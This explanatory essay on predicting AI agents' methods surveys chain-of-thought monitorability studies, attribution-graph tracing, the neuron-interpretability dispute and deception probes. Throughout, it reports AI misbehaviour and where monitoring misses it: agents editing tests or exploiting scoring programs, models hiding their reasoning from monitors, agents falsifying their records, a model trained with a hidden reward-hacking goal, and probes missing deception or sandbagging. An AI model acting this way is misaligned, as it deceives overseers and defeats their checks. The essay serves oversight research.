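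### Hints that models use and don't mention

The best-known evidence against trusting the chain of thought comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. These rates depend on which model does the checking, since a newer model finds the hint acknowledged more often than an older one does in the same text from R1.

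*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* compares models trained to reason at length with ordinary ones. With the professor hint, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7 percent on the paper's measure, and the ordinary Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9 percent. The study also counts cases where a model kept its correct answer despite a misleading hint. Many models don't mention the hint in these cases either, but this is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a hint that didn't change the answer may have played no part in the reasoning.

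A chain of thought can leave out the cause of a model's choice even when nobody has planted that cause. Karvonen and colleagues asked a small reasoning model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model picked it in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30.

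In another of their examples, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, it planned the story's geopolitics in its reasoning but didn't discuss how to portray him. When an invented name replaced Wilson's, the character was peace-seeking in only 3 of 30 responses. Nothing in the reasoning was false, but a reader could not have used it to predict that the model would ignore the request.

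Many researchers nevertheless treat the chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), a critique of this habit, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought presented it as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

### When a model has to write its steps down

A model can use a hint that names the answer within a single pass through its layers, so it does not need to write anything about the hint. But each pass allows only a limited amount of computation. If a task needs more consecutive steps than that, as a long calculation does, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back.

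*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes necessity, where a model has to write down its reasoning to do a task, from propensity, its tendency to write its reasoning down whether or not it has to. A change in training could remove the propensity, but the necessity lasts until the model can do the task without writing. Necessity guarantees only that the steps are somewhere in the text, not that a person can understand them.

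METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) tested this idea by making Anthropic's hints harder. METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve or guess, and wrote 131 clues to the answers. One clue was a record of a software change that gave the answer as the length of a phrase plus 4,002. Another was a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta, and the model had to add four to the solution. To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR asked the models to solve each clue without it.

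METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that a model could not use without writing out its steps. In only three did a model plausibly hide both its steps and its use of the clue, and METR thought it might have mislabeled those three. This standard of faithfulness was relaxed, since a model passed if it wrote out the arithmetic while claiming to have seen the numbers in a dream. When METR counted reasoning as faithful only if the model admitted using the clue, models often failed, even with complex clues.

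The relaxed standard is often enough for predicting methods. An operator doesn't need a coding agent to say that it is cheating if its chain of thought shows it working out how the scoring program compares results. METR also gave another model the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used a clue. This detector correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 percent of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on clues so simple that the solver had no need to write about them.

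An operator looking for a rare method would still face many false alarms. If one run in 1,000 used the method, 100,000 runs would include 100 real cases, and a detector with METR's accuracy would find about 99 of them. It would also flag about 3,800 of the other runs, so only about one alarm in 40 would be correct. METR's conditions were favourable in other ways too. Its prompts made the models use the clues reliably, which may have made them mention the clues more often. However, METR found that modest efforts to make the models hide their reasoning changed little.

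The argument implies that some of the coding agent's methods should be easier to anticipate than others. Finding a flaw in a scoring program, building a tool to exploit it and covering the traces takes many dependent steps, so the agent will probably have to write about them. Changing an expected value from 41 to 42 takes only one step, so the agent might do it with no written reasoning beforehand, and the first sign would be the edit command itself.

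### Monitorability in 2026

Monitorability is the degree to which someone can detect or predict the behaviour they care about by reading the chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) measures two parts of it. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same answer. Several frontier models scored highly on both when tested on difficult benchmarks. The team warns that the measure describes default behaviour and can't replace tests of models trying to evade a monitor.

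In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought. According to *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Can't Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026), the company gave 13 reasoning models simple instructions about the wording of their reasoning, across more than 13,000 tasks, and the models mostly failed to follow them. This was good news for operators, because a model that can't follow an instruction to avoid a word is unlikely to be able to keep a whole plan out of its reasoning.

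GPT-6 Astra, released in September, weakened that reassurance. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent for controlling its chain of thought, up from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests that pushed it to do so. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial" decrease in monitorability across most output lengths.

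OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that any evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as we would expect from the argument from necessity. A model that can hide its reasoning may not do so in ordinary work.

But the decline makes other encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. If the system that raised those flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to less revealing text rather than better behaviour. OpenAI has also revised Astra's system card to stress that its figures for reasoning about graders and monitors cover only what the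 model writes down.

Changes in design could reduce monitorability further. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which can repeat part of its computation before it writes the next token. The safety experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its example and extend the technique until models did all their reasoning without writing any of it down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

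*Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) reports that further training can make the chain of thought more useful to a monitor.

### What a stated plan tells an operator, and what silence does

An operator can ask the agent for a plan before it does anything, and can measure whether such plans are useful:

1. Choose a few hundred past or realistic tasks, and fix the categories of method in advance.
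2. Have the agent write a plan for each task.
3. Ask a reviewer to predict the method from the task and the agent's past rates.
4. Give the reviewer the plan and ask again.
5. Run the agent in a contained copy of the project, classify what it did from the commands it ran and the files it changed, and calculate NSG.

The last step should not rely on the agent's own summary, since agents can falsify their records, as some did during the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewer's errors should also go into two groups: plans that announced an unwanted method the agent didn't use, and plans that didn't mention an unwanted method the agent went on to use.

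A plan to do something unwanted deserves more weight than a plan to behave well. If an agent writes "I'll make the comparison always return true", it has found the method and is considering it, which is enough reason to stop the run even if the agent might have changed its mind. A plan such as "I'll repair the rounding function" only describes how the agent means to start. The agent may not know yet that the repair is impossible, and the plan doesn't show what it will do when it finds out. The operator could ask for a new plan each time the agent gets stuck, or have a monitor read the chain of thought before each risky command.

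The more often an agent writes down a plan before acting on it, the more strongly the absence of a written plan suggests that it won't act. Suppose an agent edits the tests in 200 of 10,000 runs, and in 160 of those it first writes that it will. In another 49 runs it writes this but doesn't do it. It therefore edits the tests in 160 of the 209 runs with a written plan, or 77 percent. It also edits them in 40 of the 9,791 runs without one, or 0.4 percent, compared with 2 percent of all runs.

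If the system's chain of thought instead mentions only a quarter of its edits, about the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints, then 150 of the 9,901 runs with no stated plan contain an edit. That is 1.5 percent, so a chain of thought with no stated plan barely changes the forecast.

The operator may see even less than this calculation assumes, because several developers show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, and a summary can omit the sentence that announces the method. Systems also announce some methods more often than others, so a high rate of announcement for elaborate attacks on the scoring program is weak evidence of a high rate for one-line edits to a test.

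To estimate how often the chain of thought reveals a method, the operator needs runs in which the agent used the method and someone discovered this without relying on the chain of thought, for example by comparing the files before and after. There are no such runs for a method that has never appeared, so the operator has only the argument from necessity. By that argument, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the method is somewhat reassuring if the method is too complicated for the agent to carry out without writing.

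## Tracing the computation behind an answer

A model's written reasoning can leave out steps that led to its answer, but those steps still took place in its activations. Researchers with access to the activations can work backwards from a single output token to look for the parts of the network that made it likely. One tool for this is the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing that output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic makes these graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model at the time.

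### From neurons to features

Each layer of a transformer contains many simple units called neurons, which transform the activations at one position in the text. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, which makes it hard to explain the computation neuron by neuron. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept across many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

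A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the concepts. It converts the activations at one point in the model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature. Because only a few features can be active at once, a feature often represents something a person can recognise, such as the state of Texas.

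A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not what the network does to them next. A transcoder models that next step by learning to reproduce the output of a layer's neurons from their input, using its own sparse features. Researchers can then substitute it for the neurons. Anthropic uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

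If xₖ is the list of activations entering layer k, the features at that layer are

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ),

where Eₖ is a table of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The substitute for the output of layer n adds up the contributions of all features read at that layer or earlier:

ŷₙ = D₁ₙa₁ + D₂ₙa₂ + … + Dₙₙaₙ.

Each table Dₖₙ converts the features read at layer k into a contribution to layer n. Training adjusts the tables to reduce the squared difference between ŷₙ and the layer's real output, plus a penalty on active features. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average token activates about 235 of them.

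### Building and testing the graph

Anthropic's procedure for one prompt has six steps:

1. Run the model, and record its activations and its attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on every other position.
2. Build a copy of the model in which transcoder features replace the neurons. Fix the attention patterns at their recorded values, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the real activations.
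3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output token.
4. Prune the graph by deleting the features and connections with little influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group those with related meanings.
6. Change some of the features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

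Fixing the attention patterns makes the third step simple arithmetic. The contribution of feature s to feature t is the activation of s multiplied by the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. The contributions to t add up to its total input, and t activates if this total exceeds the threshold.

For pruning, the researchers ignore the signs of the contributions and rescale them so that each feature's inputs sum to 1. They then count influence along every route. Suppose feature X supplies 0.2 of the output's input directly. X also supplies 0.6 of the input to feature Y, which supplies 0.5 of the output's input. The influence of X is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. If A is the table of all these shares, the table of total influence is

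B = A + A² + A³ + …,

where A² covers routes with two connections, A³ routes with three, and so on.

A smaller graph is easier to read but explains less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give each graph a completeness score, roughly the share of important inputs that come from features in the graph rather than from error terms or deleted features. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58.

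The copy always gives the same output as the original on the chosen prompt, because the error terms correct for every difference. This agreement is therefore no evidence that the graph is right, and the evidence has to come from the last step. In one example, Haiku was given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas and completed it with "Austin". The graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The researchers turned down the Texas features and turned on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

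### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, several routes run in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. Another works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which promotes answers ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

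Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which ends in 8 as 9 plus 9 does. But suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 plus 6 ends in 2. The traced account was more reliable for predicting which part of the answer would change than what it would change to.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but nothing in the graph resembles it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. Most tests of whether an explanation is faithful can only compare it with the model's behaviour, but here the researchers could compare it with an independent account of the computation.

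The difference could matter to someone forecasting the model's mistakes. Forgetting to carry the 1 would give 85, while a poor estimate of the size could give either 85 or 105.

The lookup feature also appeared in contexts that look nothing like arithmetic exercises. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when the next period would end, and in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the lookup features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the model changed the year to 1998. The mechanism found on one prompt had let them correctly predict the effect of a change on a very different one, and predicting a model's methods requires this kind of transfer.

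### A rhyme chosen before the line

Addition produces its answer at once, while an agent's method takes many steps. Writing a rhyming couplet is closer to planning. When the researchers gave Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to pick a rhyme when it reached the last word.

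These features also influenced the words before the end of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison at the end. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led to "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word in 70 percent of cases.

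Someone who read the features at the line break could therefore have made a good guess at the line's last word before the model wrote it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, and the graph does not show which. For the "rabbit" couplet, changing the plan worked at the line break but had no effect at any other token they tried.

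### A hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden goal. It sought high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, by exploiting their known biases. One supposed bias was toward poems followed by a second rhyme about the task. The model often added such a rhyme, although its training had never rewarded that particular habit.

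The graphs showed that features for reward-model biases contributed to this behaviour. Suppressing them cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48 to 12 percent. In another conversation, the model tended to follow a list of law schools with advice to call the emergency services. Suppressing the features cut the rate of this advice from 42 to 6 percent.

The same features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant. This is promising for an operator, because a disposition that is always active might show up on harmless prompts before it affects an important task. But the researchers already knew the goal. An operator usually has to search for an unwanted goal without knowing what it would look like, and training may not have tied that goal to every conversation.

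### How often tracing works

These examples are all successes the researchers chose to publish. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The transcoder's features are an imperfect substitute for the neurons. When the largest transcoder replaced the neurons of an 18-layer research model, without error terms, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 percent of test prompts. The test used tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so easier tokens would match more often. If matches were independent, the substitute would match ten such tokens in a row about once in 1,000 attempts.

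The researchers also compared the effects of changing a feature in the original model and in the error-corrected copy. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar (about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. So a graph can describe the computation roughly and still be wrong about how a change will spread through the network.

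The graphs omit some of what an operator most wants to know. They take the attention patterns as given, so they do not explain why the model attended to one part of the text and not another. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that Haiku answered B because of a feature on option B, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the correct year. A graph of a coding agent choosing between a repair and a special case might similarly show the choice but not the comparison that produced it.

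Graphs also normally show only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default and which familiar names suppress. If the model invents an answer about a familiar name, it does so partly because those features were inactive. Similarly, an agent might edit the tests because something suppressed the features that normally prevent it. The researchers could add inactive features to a graph, but they would have to guess which of many millions to include.

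Tracing can also fail on unusual inputs. When a user scrambled the spelling of a request for password-stealing software, Haiku refused, but the part of the graph covering the scrambled words was almost entirely error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder works worst on text unlike its training data, and an attacker can produce such text deliberately.

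A feature's label can also mislead. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. An operator who monitored one feature for editing tests could therefore miss test editing in another setting. Even in arithmetic, where the researchers could check every two-digit sum, they mislabelled some features at first. They expect worse mistakes with subtler concepts, such as the many gradations of refusal.

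Lindsey and colleagues conclude that failing to find a problem would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous mechanism, and tracing would find it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing would lower the probability that a model has such a mechanism from 10 percent to 0.075/0.975, or about 7.7 percent.

The tools have since become much easier to obtain. Anthropic released an open-source library that produces attribution graphs for models with public weights. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, together published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features. By June 2026, the site listed sparse autoencoders for newer open models such as Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Outsiders can therefore repeat this sort of analysis on recent models, but having features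 for a model does not show that tracing works on more of its prompts.

### Concepts that people have no name for

Readers of a graph must understand the concept each label names. A system that surpasses people may use concepts that are new to them, which could prevent them from tracing its methods. Schut and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *PNAS* paper using AlphaZero, a superhuman DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

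"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" describes a search for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. The researchers kept the concepts that seemed absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts and studied AlphaZero's choices. All four did better when they tried new positions afterward.

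An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero preferred, so the grandmasters had become better at predicting a system that could beat them. Four grandmasters are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. They were also among the best players in the world, working in a game with fixed rules. Still, the result suggests that people may be able to learn some of a superior system's unfamiliar methods.

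### The dispute over "clean" neurons

Attribution graphs inherit the errors of the transcoder, which researchers need only if a model's own neurons are too tangled to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that neurons are mostly readable. He had helped establish the opposite view, and he presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

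Much of the case rests on a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. The neuron responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had treated it as an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He attributes the confusing neurons in the last layer to poor architecture and weak tools. He reports that later architectural improvements make 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change to the model's size or training data.

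He argues that a neuron that seems to mix concepts has usually spread from one idea to related ones, which he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. In another model, a neuron for "pr" also responded to Bengali text and to strings of encoded characters. These inputs looked unrelated until he translated the Bengali and decoded the strings, which contained "pr" words.

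The essay's best-known figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audit counts neuron poles, the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activation. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that about 90 percent of the poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

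Enthusiasts compare the 90 percent with the 1.7 percent of neurons that Cammarata managed to interpret in the older model GPT-2 XL in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, warns that these figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70 percent had one main meaning. Random sampling could put that figure off by about four percentage points either way, but changing what counts as interpreting a neuron could shift it much more.

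Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too broadly and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the InceptionV1 neuron still detects cats and cars, whose common feature is the V shape. Whether the neuron has one meaning or two depends on how broadly a meaning is defined.

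The *NeuronScope* method (2026) takes the opposite approach. It breaks a neuron's responses into small testable conditions and groups them into clusters, so one neuron might have separate entries for causation and prepositions. A researcher might look for one broad description that unites these entries or keep them separate. For an operator, the better description is the one that helps them predict more accurately which new texts will activate the neuron and what will happen when it activates.

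Showing that most neurons respond to only one concept would not settle the argument about superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an earlier essay on the Alignment Forum, explains that neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, without superposition. Polysemanticity is observed in single neurons, while superposition is a claim about how the whole network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

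Other critics think the essay offers little that is new. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded it as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. That estimate could be right even if individual neurons are readable, because naming a neuron does not explain how it combines with millions of others. Cammarata has promised a technical companion paper, but it had not appeared when IBTimes UK described the dispute, so outsiders had little basis for checking the audit.

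### What 90 percent leaves out

Nanda's other objection concerns completeness, the degree to which an explanation accounts for everything in the network that affects the behaviour. Researchers who understand part of what a neuron does may find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that also contributes to a plan to take over the world, but only when it fires together with a representation of socks. Someone who studied the neuron alone would correctly label it as a neuron for pointed objects but miss its role in the plan.

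Small gaps in understanding add up along a chain of steps. Suppose researchers understand 90 percent of units, and a computation passes through ten units whose chances of being understood are independent. The chance that they understand the whole path is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The chance of understanding every unit on a 50-unit path is about 0.5 percent. Understanding every unit on a ten-unit path 95 percent of the time would require understanding about 99.5 percent of all units. If the definition of "understood" also includes poles with two related jobs, the share of units understood rises to 97 percent and the chance for a ten-unit path rises to about 74 percent.

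Independence is only a simplifying assumption. If the misunderstood units are clustered, many paths will avoid them completely. But those units might also be the ones that produce unusual behaviour, which would be worse for safety than the average suggests. Cammarata compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece understood limits what the neighbouring pieces can be. Completing a map might then be easier than the difficulty of the first half suggests.

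Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of the founders of the field, has been less hopeful. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that a large fraction of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

An explanation may also seem convincing when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, 1,000 tests should produce about 50.

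*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adapts the dead salmon brain-scan study to BERT, a language model. It runs 300 film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. Some of the activations still correlate with whether the review was favourable, and a simple probe trained on them predicts this better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the correlations, but the paper warns of harder cases in which an effect is well above chance yet no larger than in a random network.

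The same problem affects the features in attribution graphs. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features even from transformers with random weights. One plausible reason is that text is itself structured, and a random network preserves some of that structure. A feature that responds only to legal vocabulary may therefore reflect the structure of the text rather than anything the model learned.

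The obvious check is to apply the same method to a randomised copy of the network and count only findings that are clearly stronger in the trained network. The paper also suggests randomising one part at a time, or using a copy from early in training, to find out where an effect comes from. It calls this test a low bar. Passing it shows that an explanation depends on what the network learned, but not that the explanation is correct.

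Changing features in the real model, as Anthropic does, provides stronger evidence than readable labels do. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which even intervention-based methods produced explanations of random networks.

### When several explanations fit

Two incompatible explanations of a network can pass the same tests. Statisticians call something identifiable if the available observations allow only one answer, and explanations of networks are often not identifiable. Méloux and colleagues searched very small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

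Sometimes the cause is redundancy. A coding agent might leave the tests alone because of two mechanisms, either of which would be enough. One responds to the operator's instruction not to edit them, and the other to their location in a folder marked as protected. A researcher who keeps only the first mechanism still sees good behaviour and concludes that the agent follows instructions, while one who keeps only the second concludes that it respects protected folders. Each explanation fails when only the other mechanism applies. For example, if the next project keeps its tests in an ordinary folder but the instructions still forbid editing them, the agent will leave them alone, but the second explanation predicts that nothing will hold it back.

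Switching off either mechanism alone would reveal nothing, because the other would compensate. Switching off both would expose the redundancy, but only if the researcher had thought of both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions for such problems. When there are no redundant mechanisms but several explanations fit the observations equally well, it recommends narrowing the kinds of explanation researchers accept, for example by preferring simpler ones.

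An operator can also test two conflicting explanations by running the agent in a situation where they predict different actions. The result will count against at least one of them.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Because of these difficulties, researchers disagree about what interpretability should aim for. Barez and colleagues contrast ambitious interpretability, which seeks a complete account of how a network works, with pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by whether they help with particular safety tasks.

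Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards a more pragmatic approach. In March 2025 it gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, reporting that they had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay Nanda and his colleagues published that December, proposes choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first.

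Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in a reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, that the older aim of complete understanding was still worth pursuing and that the field had made progress towards it. One example is OpenAI's training of small transformers in which most of the weights are zero. Each unit then has few connections, so researchers can isolate simpler mechanisms.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for a more rigorous version of the pragmatic approach. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which researchers should judge by its predictions and how uncertain they are. This standard suits an operator who wants to know whether a tool improves forecasts of a coding agent's usual method. The operator can compare forecast errors with and without the tool, as in the simulatability tests of written explanations.

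A measurable task is less useful when the goal is to rule out a method. Researchers can test a detector for test editing on examples they already have, but they have no examples of a method nobody has seen. A complete account of the network could in principle rule such a method out, which is the best argument for trying to produce one. But nothing close to one exists for a large model, so an operator who needs an answer this year can't rely on this approach.

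### From one token to a whole run

An attribution graph explains only one token, so tracing a whole run would take a graph for every token the model writes. A coding agent that makes 200 tool calls and writes 500 tokens around each one would need 100,000 graphs. At 55 nodes each, about the size of the pruned acronym example, they would contain 5.5 million nodes. The unpruned graphs would be far larger, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, and by the end of the run the prompt includes much of what the agent has read and written.

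An operator could save work by tracing only the important tokens, but may not know which those are. If an agent edits a test at step 180, the graph for the edit command may lead back to a sentence at step 150 where the agent claimed that the test was wrong. Explaining that sentence takes another graph, which may lead to an error message at step 40. Some of these links run through attention, which the graphs don't explain, and others run through the agent's files and tools, which are outside the network.

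In the rhyme example, the plan was visible at one line break, so someone could easily have looked in the wrong place even though the couplet was only two lines long. Nobody has identified an equivalent point in a software project at which an agent settles on its method.

Attribution graphs also come too late for some decisions, because researchers build them after the model has produced the token they want to explain. A graph can still help an investigation, and a mechanism that recurs across many prompts can support a forecast, as the lookup feature did. But an operator deciding whether to let a command run has only seconds and needs a signal before the command takes effect. Probes can supply one at every token with little compute, though they don't show step by step where the signal came from.

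## Reading what a model is considering from its activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is lying. The model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe adds very little computation. Other tools turn the activations into a list of words or into whole sentences. An operator would like to use these readings to identify an agent's method before the agent carries it out.

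### Training a probe and setting its threshold

A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes four steps to build:

1. Collect texts that have the property and texts that don't, and label them 1 and 0.
2. Run the model on each text and record the activations at one layer, usually near the middle.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b that give high scores to texts labelled 1 and low scores to the rest.
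4. Choose a threshold. A score above it raises an alarm.

If xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, the score for a text of n tokens is

score = σ((w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

To train a probe to detect when a coding agent edits tests, the operator would need recorded runs in which the agent did so. A probe trained on activations from the edit command can recognise an edit in progress. To predict the edit, the operator would have to train the probe on activations from earlier in the run, which might not contain information about whether the agent will edit the tests.

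A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers set the threshold for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave a weight of 50 to a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a false alarm on a legitimate security question, then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error.

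### Deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built a well-known probe to detect a model's own deception. They gave a model simple factual statements as if it had written them, once after telling it to pretend to be honest and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive, and trained the probe to tell the two cases apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the procedure leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. The probe might be trained on the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the statement true or false, so it has to rely on the intention that the instruction produced.

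The usual measure of such a probe is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999 for the original probe on strategic deception, which included concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The probe used activations from the response itself, so it detected deception as it happened rather than predicting it.

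Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. The average AUC was only 0.689. On one set, where the prompts pressed the model to contradict facts it knew, the AUC was 0.374, so the probe usually scored honest responses higher than deceptive ones.

The team then trained probes with instructions about particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Choosing the best of these probes for each set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797, but a single probe chosen for all ten sets using separate examples averaged 0.721. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained about 71 percent of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or of facts.

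The activations usually contained the information. When the team trained a probe on part of a set and tested it on the rest, its AUC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten sets. But a probe detects whatever distinguished its training examples, which may not distinguish the next case. An operator who trains a probe on edited tests cannot be sure that it will respond when the agent redefines equality. It may also respond to something harmless, as earlier deception probes did to fiction and role-play.

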